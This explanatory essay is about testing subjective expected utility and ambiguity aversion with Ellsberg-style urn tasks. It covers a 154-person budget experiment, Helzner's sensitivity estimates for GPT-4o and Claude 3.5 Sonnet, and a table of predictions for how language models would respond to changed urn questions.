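In August 2026, Andrews wrote that there appeared to be no revealed-preference tests of SEU on data from language models, and none seems to have come out by early December. The closest studies don't involve unknown odds. In 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods. Andrews reports average scores above 0.997 on Afriat's index, higher than people score in comparable experiments, but using only two goods makes the test easier to pass. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*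 applied similar checks to newer models, but its portfolios had a stated average return and risk.

### Three colours and fifty budgets

*Ever since Ellsberg*, by Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, analyses an experiment that gave people the harder test. In two Californian laboratories, 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets. The set-up matches the three-colour urn. One asset paid out in a state with a known probability of 1/3 (red), and each of the other two paid out in one of two states (yellow and black) that shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. A computer set the prices at random in each round, and one of the 50 rounds determined the person's payment.

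A third colour with known odds makes it possible to separate ambiguity aversion from plain inconsistency. Suppose someone with $35 makes these two choices:

| | Yellow | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in choice 1 | $2 | $3 | $6 |
| Tickets bought | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Prices in choice 2 | $6 | $3 | $2 |
| Tickets bought | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In choice 1, swapping the red and yellow amounts would have saved $1, so if this person's probabilities are fixed, they must consider red more likely than yellow. By the same reasoning, choice 2 means they consider red more likely than black. The probabilities of yellow and black would then each be below 1/3, but they have to add up to 2/3, so these purchases show the Ellsberg pattern.

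However, the choices are not circular. Each mix would have cost $43 at the other choice's prices, so the person never chose one when they could have afforded the other. A maxmin agent that puts the chance of yellow anywhere between 21% and 46% could buy exactly these tickets.

The researchers scored every participant against several standards. As with Afriat's index, each score is the fraction of the budget at which the choices fit. This table gives the share of participants who scored above each level:

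| Standard | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEU with equal probabilities | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Equal probabilities, without requiring expected utility | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| α-maxmin | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Any rule that respects the known odds and treats yellow and black alike | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

Nobody fitted subjective expected utility (SEU) perfectly, and only 20 people made no circular choices. Letting yellow and black have unequal probabilities hardly improved SEU's fit. Unknown odds didn't make people less orderly. Another 168 people had faced the same task knowing that each state had a probability of 1/3, and their SEU scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the 154 people who faced unknown odds.

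A looser standard always fits at least as well as a stricter one that it includes, so the last row was bound to have the highest figures. To test whether the improvement was meaningful, the researchers simulated people who chose at random but fitted equal probabilities as closely as the real participants did. Moving to the loosest standard raised the simulated people's scores less than the real participants', so some of the participants' departures had the structure that ambiguity aversion produces.

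No rule fitted everyone. Alpha-maxmin described 66 people better than equal probabilities did, equal probabilities described 69 better, and 19 were tied. The best-fitting value of α was usually just above 0.5, which means mild caution, and was below 0.65 for nearly everyone.

One participant bought almost equal amounts of yellow and black whatever they cost. This person scored 0.943 for avoiding circular choices, 0.660 for SEU and 0.852 for α-maxmin. If language models avoid unknown odds as a matter of policy, and as uniformly as the urn questions suggest, their scores should be similar. If a model's urn answers came from a textbook or from breaking ties, there would be no reason to expect it to keep buying equal amounts as prices changed.

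But budgets, like the four urn bets, can't reveal why an agent is cautious. An agent with α = 0.6 and the full range of splits makes the same purchases as a strict maxmin agent with yellow between 27% and 40%, or a Bayesian that thinks there is a 20% chance that the tester will fill the urn against whatever it buys. All three give a weight of 0.40 to the unknown colour with the smaller payout and 0.27 to the one with the larger payout. To tell suspicion from a worst-case rule, an experimenter has to change the procedure as well as the prices.

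### Helzner's measure of sensitivity

The tests above assume a definite answer to each question, but a language model samples its answers. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* allows for this by using the same choice formula as the game study by Abels and colleagues. One parameter in the formula measures how precisely an agent follows its own values. Here the values are expected utilities, and Helzner calls the parameter the agent's sensitivity to expected utility.

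Helzner wrote 30 urn gambles with prizes from $0 to $3, at three levels of ambiguity:

- Eight gave every count. One urn held 40 red, 30 blue, 20 green and 10 white balls, which paid $3, $1, $2 and $0.
- Twelve gave some counts as limits. One urn held 90 balls, of which 30 were red and at least 15 each were black and yellow.
- Ten gave a single count, such as 30 red balls and 60 black and yellow ones in an unknown mixture.

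The models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Each first wrote a short assessment of every gamble and then chose among two to four of them at a time. Helzner posed 100 such problems in three orders at each of five temperatures, for 1,500 choices per model. The statistical analysis did not use the ball counts. It converted the written assessments into numbers and estimated each model's beliefs, utilities and sensitivity from those numbers and the choices.

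| GPT-4o temperature | Sensitivity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet temperature | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 0.2 | 56 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.5 | 82 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 0.8 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 1.0 | 66 |

When the expected utilities of two gambles differ by 0.02 on the study's scale, an agent with a sensitivity of 110 picks the better one 90% of the time, and an agent with a sensitivity of 52 picks it 74% of the time.

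GPT-4o's sensitivity very probably falls as the temperature rises (98%), as expected from a setting that makes answers more random. For Claude, the probability of a downward trend is 77%, too low to settle the matter. This gap doesn't show that the two models respond differently to temperature, because Anthropic's interface doesn't allow settings above 1. When Helzner (2026), in *Prior Calibration, Model Checks, and the Per-LLM Ellsberg Results*, estimated GPT-4o's trend without the 1.5 setting, the probability of a decline dropped to 77%, the same as Claude's.

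None of this measures ambiguity aversion, even though the gambles involve urns. If a model avoids the gamble with 60 unknown balls only because its odds are unstated, the analysis can still fit a pessimistic belief about that gamble and a high sensitivity, which makes the avoidance look like faithful maximisation of expected utility. The set-up allows this because it describes each of the 30 gambles with 32 numbers, which is enough to fit separate beliefs to every gamble. Any avoidance that beliefs can't explain lowers the sensitivity and looks like noise. The analysis also pools the three levels of ambiguity.

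Helzner suggests estimating sensitivity separately for each level of ambiguity and comparing the SEU model with an α-maxmin model. The separate estimates would show whether unknown odds make an AI system's choices less orderly. Only the comparison could begin to show whether the system was avoiding ambiguity, and then only if the choices made it possible to tell caution from pessimistic beliefs.

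### What each view predicts

Simple changes to the urn questions can help separate the explanations without a statistical model. The tests in the first five rows of the table below include the small bonus on unknown odds that rules out ties. They assume a sealed urn, except for the colour swap, which also tests for suspicion of whoever filled the urn.

Paying subjects for one question picked at random introduces the coin toss by accident. Dembo and colleagues cite an Ellsberg experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li in which this payment method roughly halved the measured ambiguity aversion. They consider it a minor worry for the 50 budgets, because subjects could not foresee the next prices. It would matter more for a prompt that contains both urn questions, so a researcher who wants to study the bets separately should put them in separate conversations and not mention any random choice between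 them.

Calling the choices incoherent is partly a judgement about behaviour that other views also predict, so in that column the table uses the predictions of a cruder habit, which is to take whichever bet has stated odds, one bet at a time. The two-ball experiment suggests that people have this habit. A model with no stable preference could give any answer, but if it is reciting Ellsberg's problem, it should avoid unknown odds most reliably when the question resembles the textbook version.

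The consistent rule in the table is maxmin with every mixture treated as possible. Its answers to the coin toss and the single draw depend on the agent considering the whole plan before it chooses. An agent that applied maxmin to one ticket at a time would give the same answers as the crude habit in those two rows, but not in the two-ball row.

Predictions in italics are inferences from a view. The others follow arguments that its defenders or critics have published.

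| Change | Consistent rule for unknown odds | Bayesian with unstated beliefs | Incoherent habit | No stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winning colour swaps | Known odds both times | Known odds both times only if it suspects a rigged urn each time | *Known odds both times* | *Textbook answer or no pattern* |
| The model names the colour | *Known odds* | Unknown odds | *Known odds* | *Textbook answer or no pattern* |
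| A coin toss picks the colour | Unknown odds | Unknown odds | *Known odds* | *No pattern* |
| Both three-colour bets settle on one draw | Unknown odds both times | *Unknown odds at least once* | *Known odds both times* | *Textbook answer or no pattern* |
| Two-ball bet | Unknown odds | Unknown odds | *Known odds* | *No pattern* |
| The wording changes | *Same choice* | Same choice, unless the wording carries information | *Same choice while the same odds are stated* | Choice often changes |
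| The question repeats in new conversations | *Same choice apart from occasional errors* | *Same choice apart from errors and near-ties* | *Same choice apart from occasional errors* | *Choice varies, except at temperatures near 0* |
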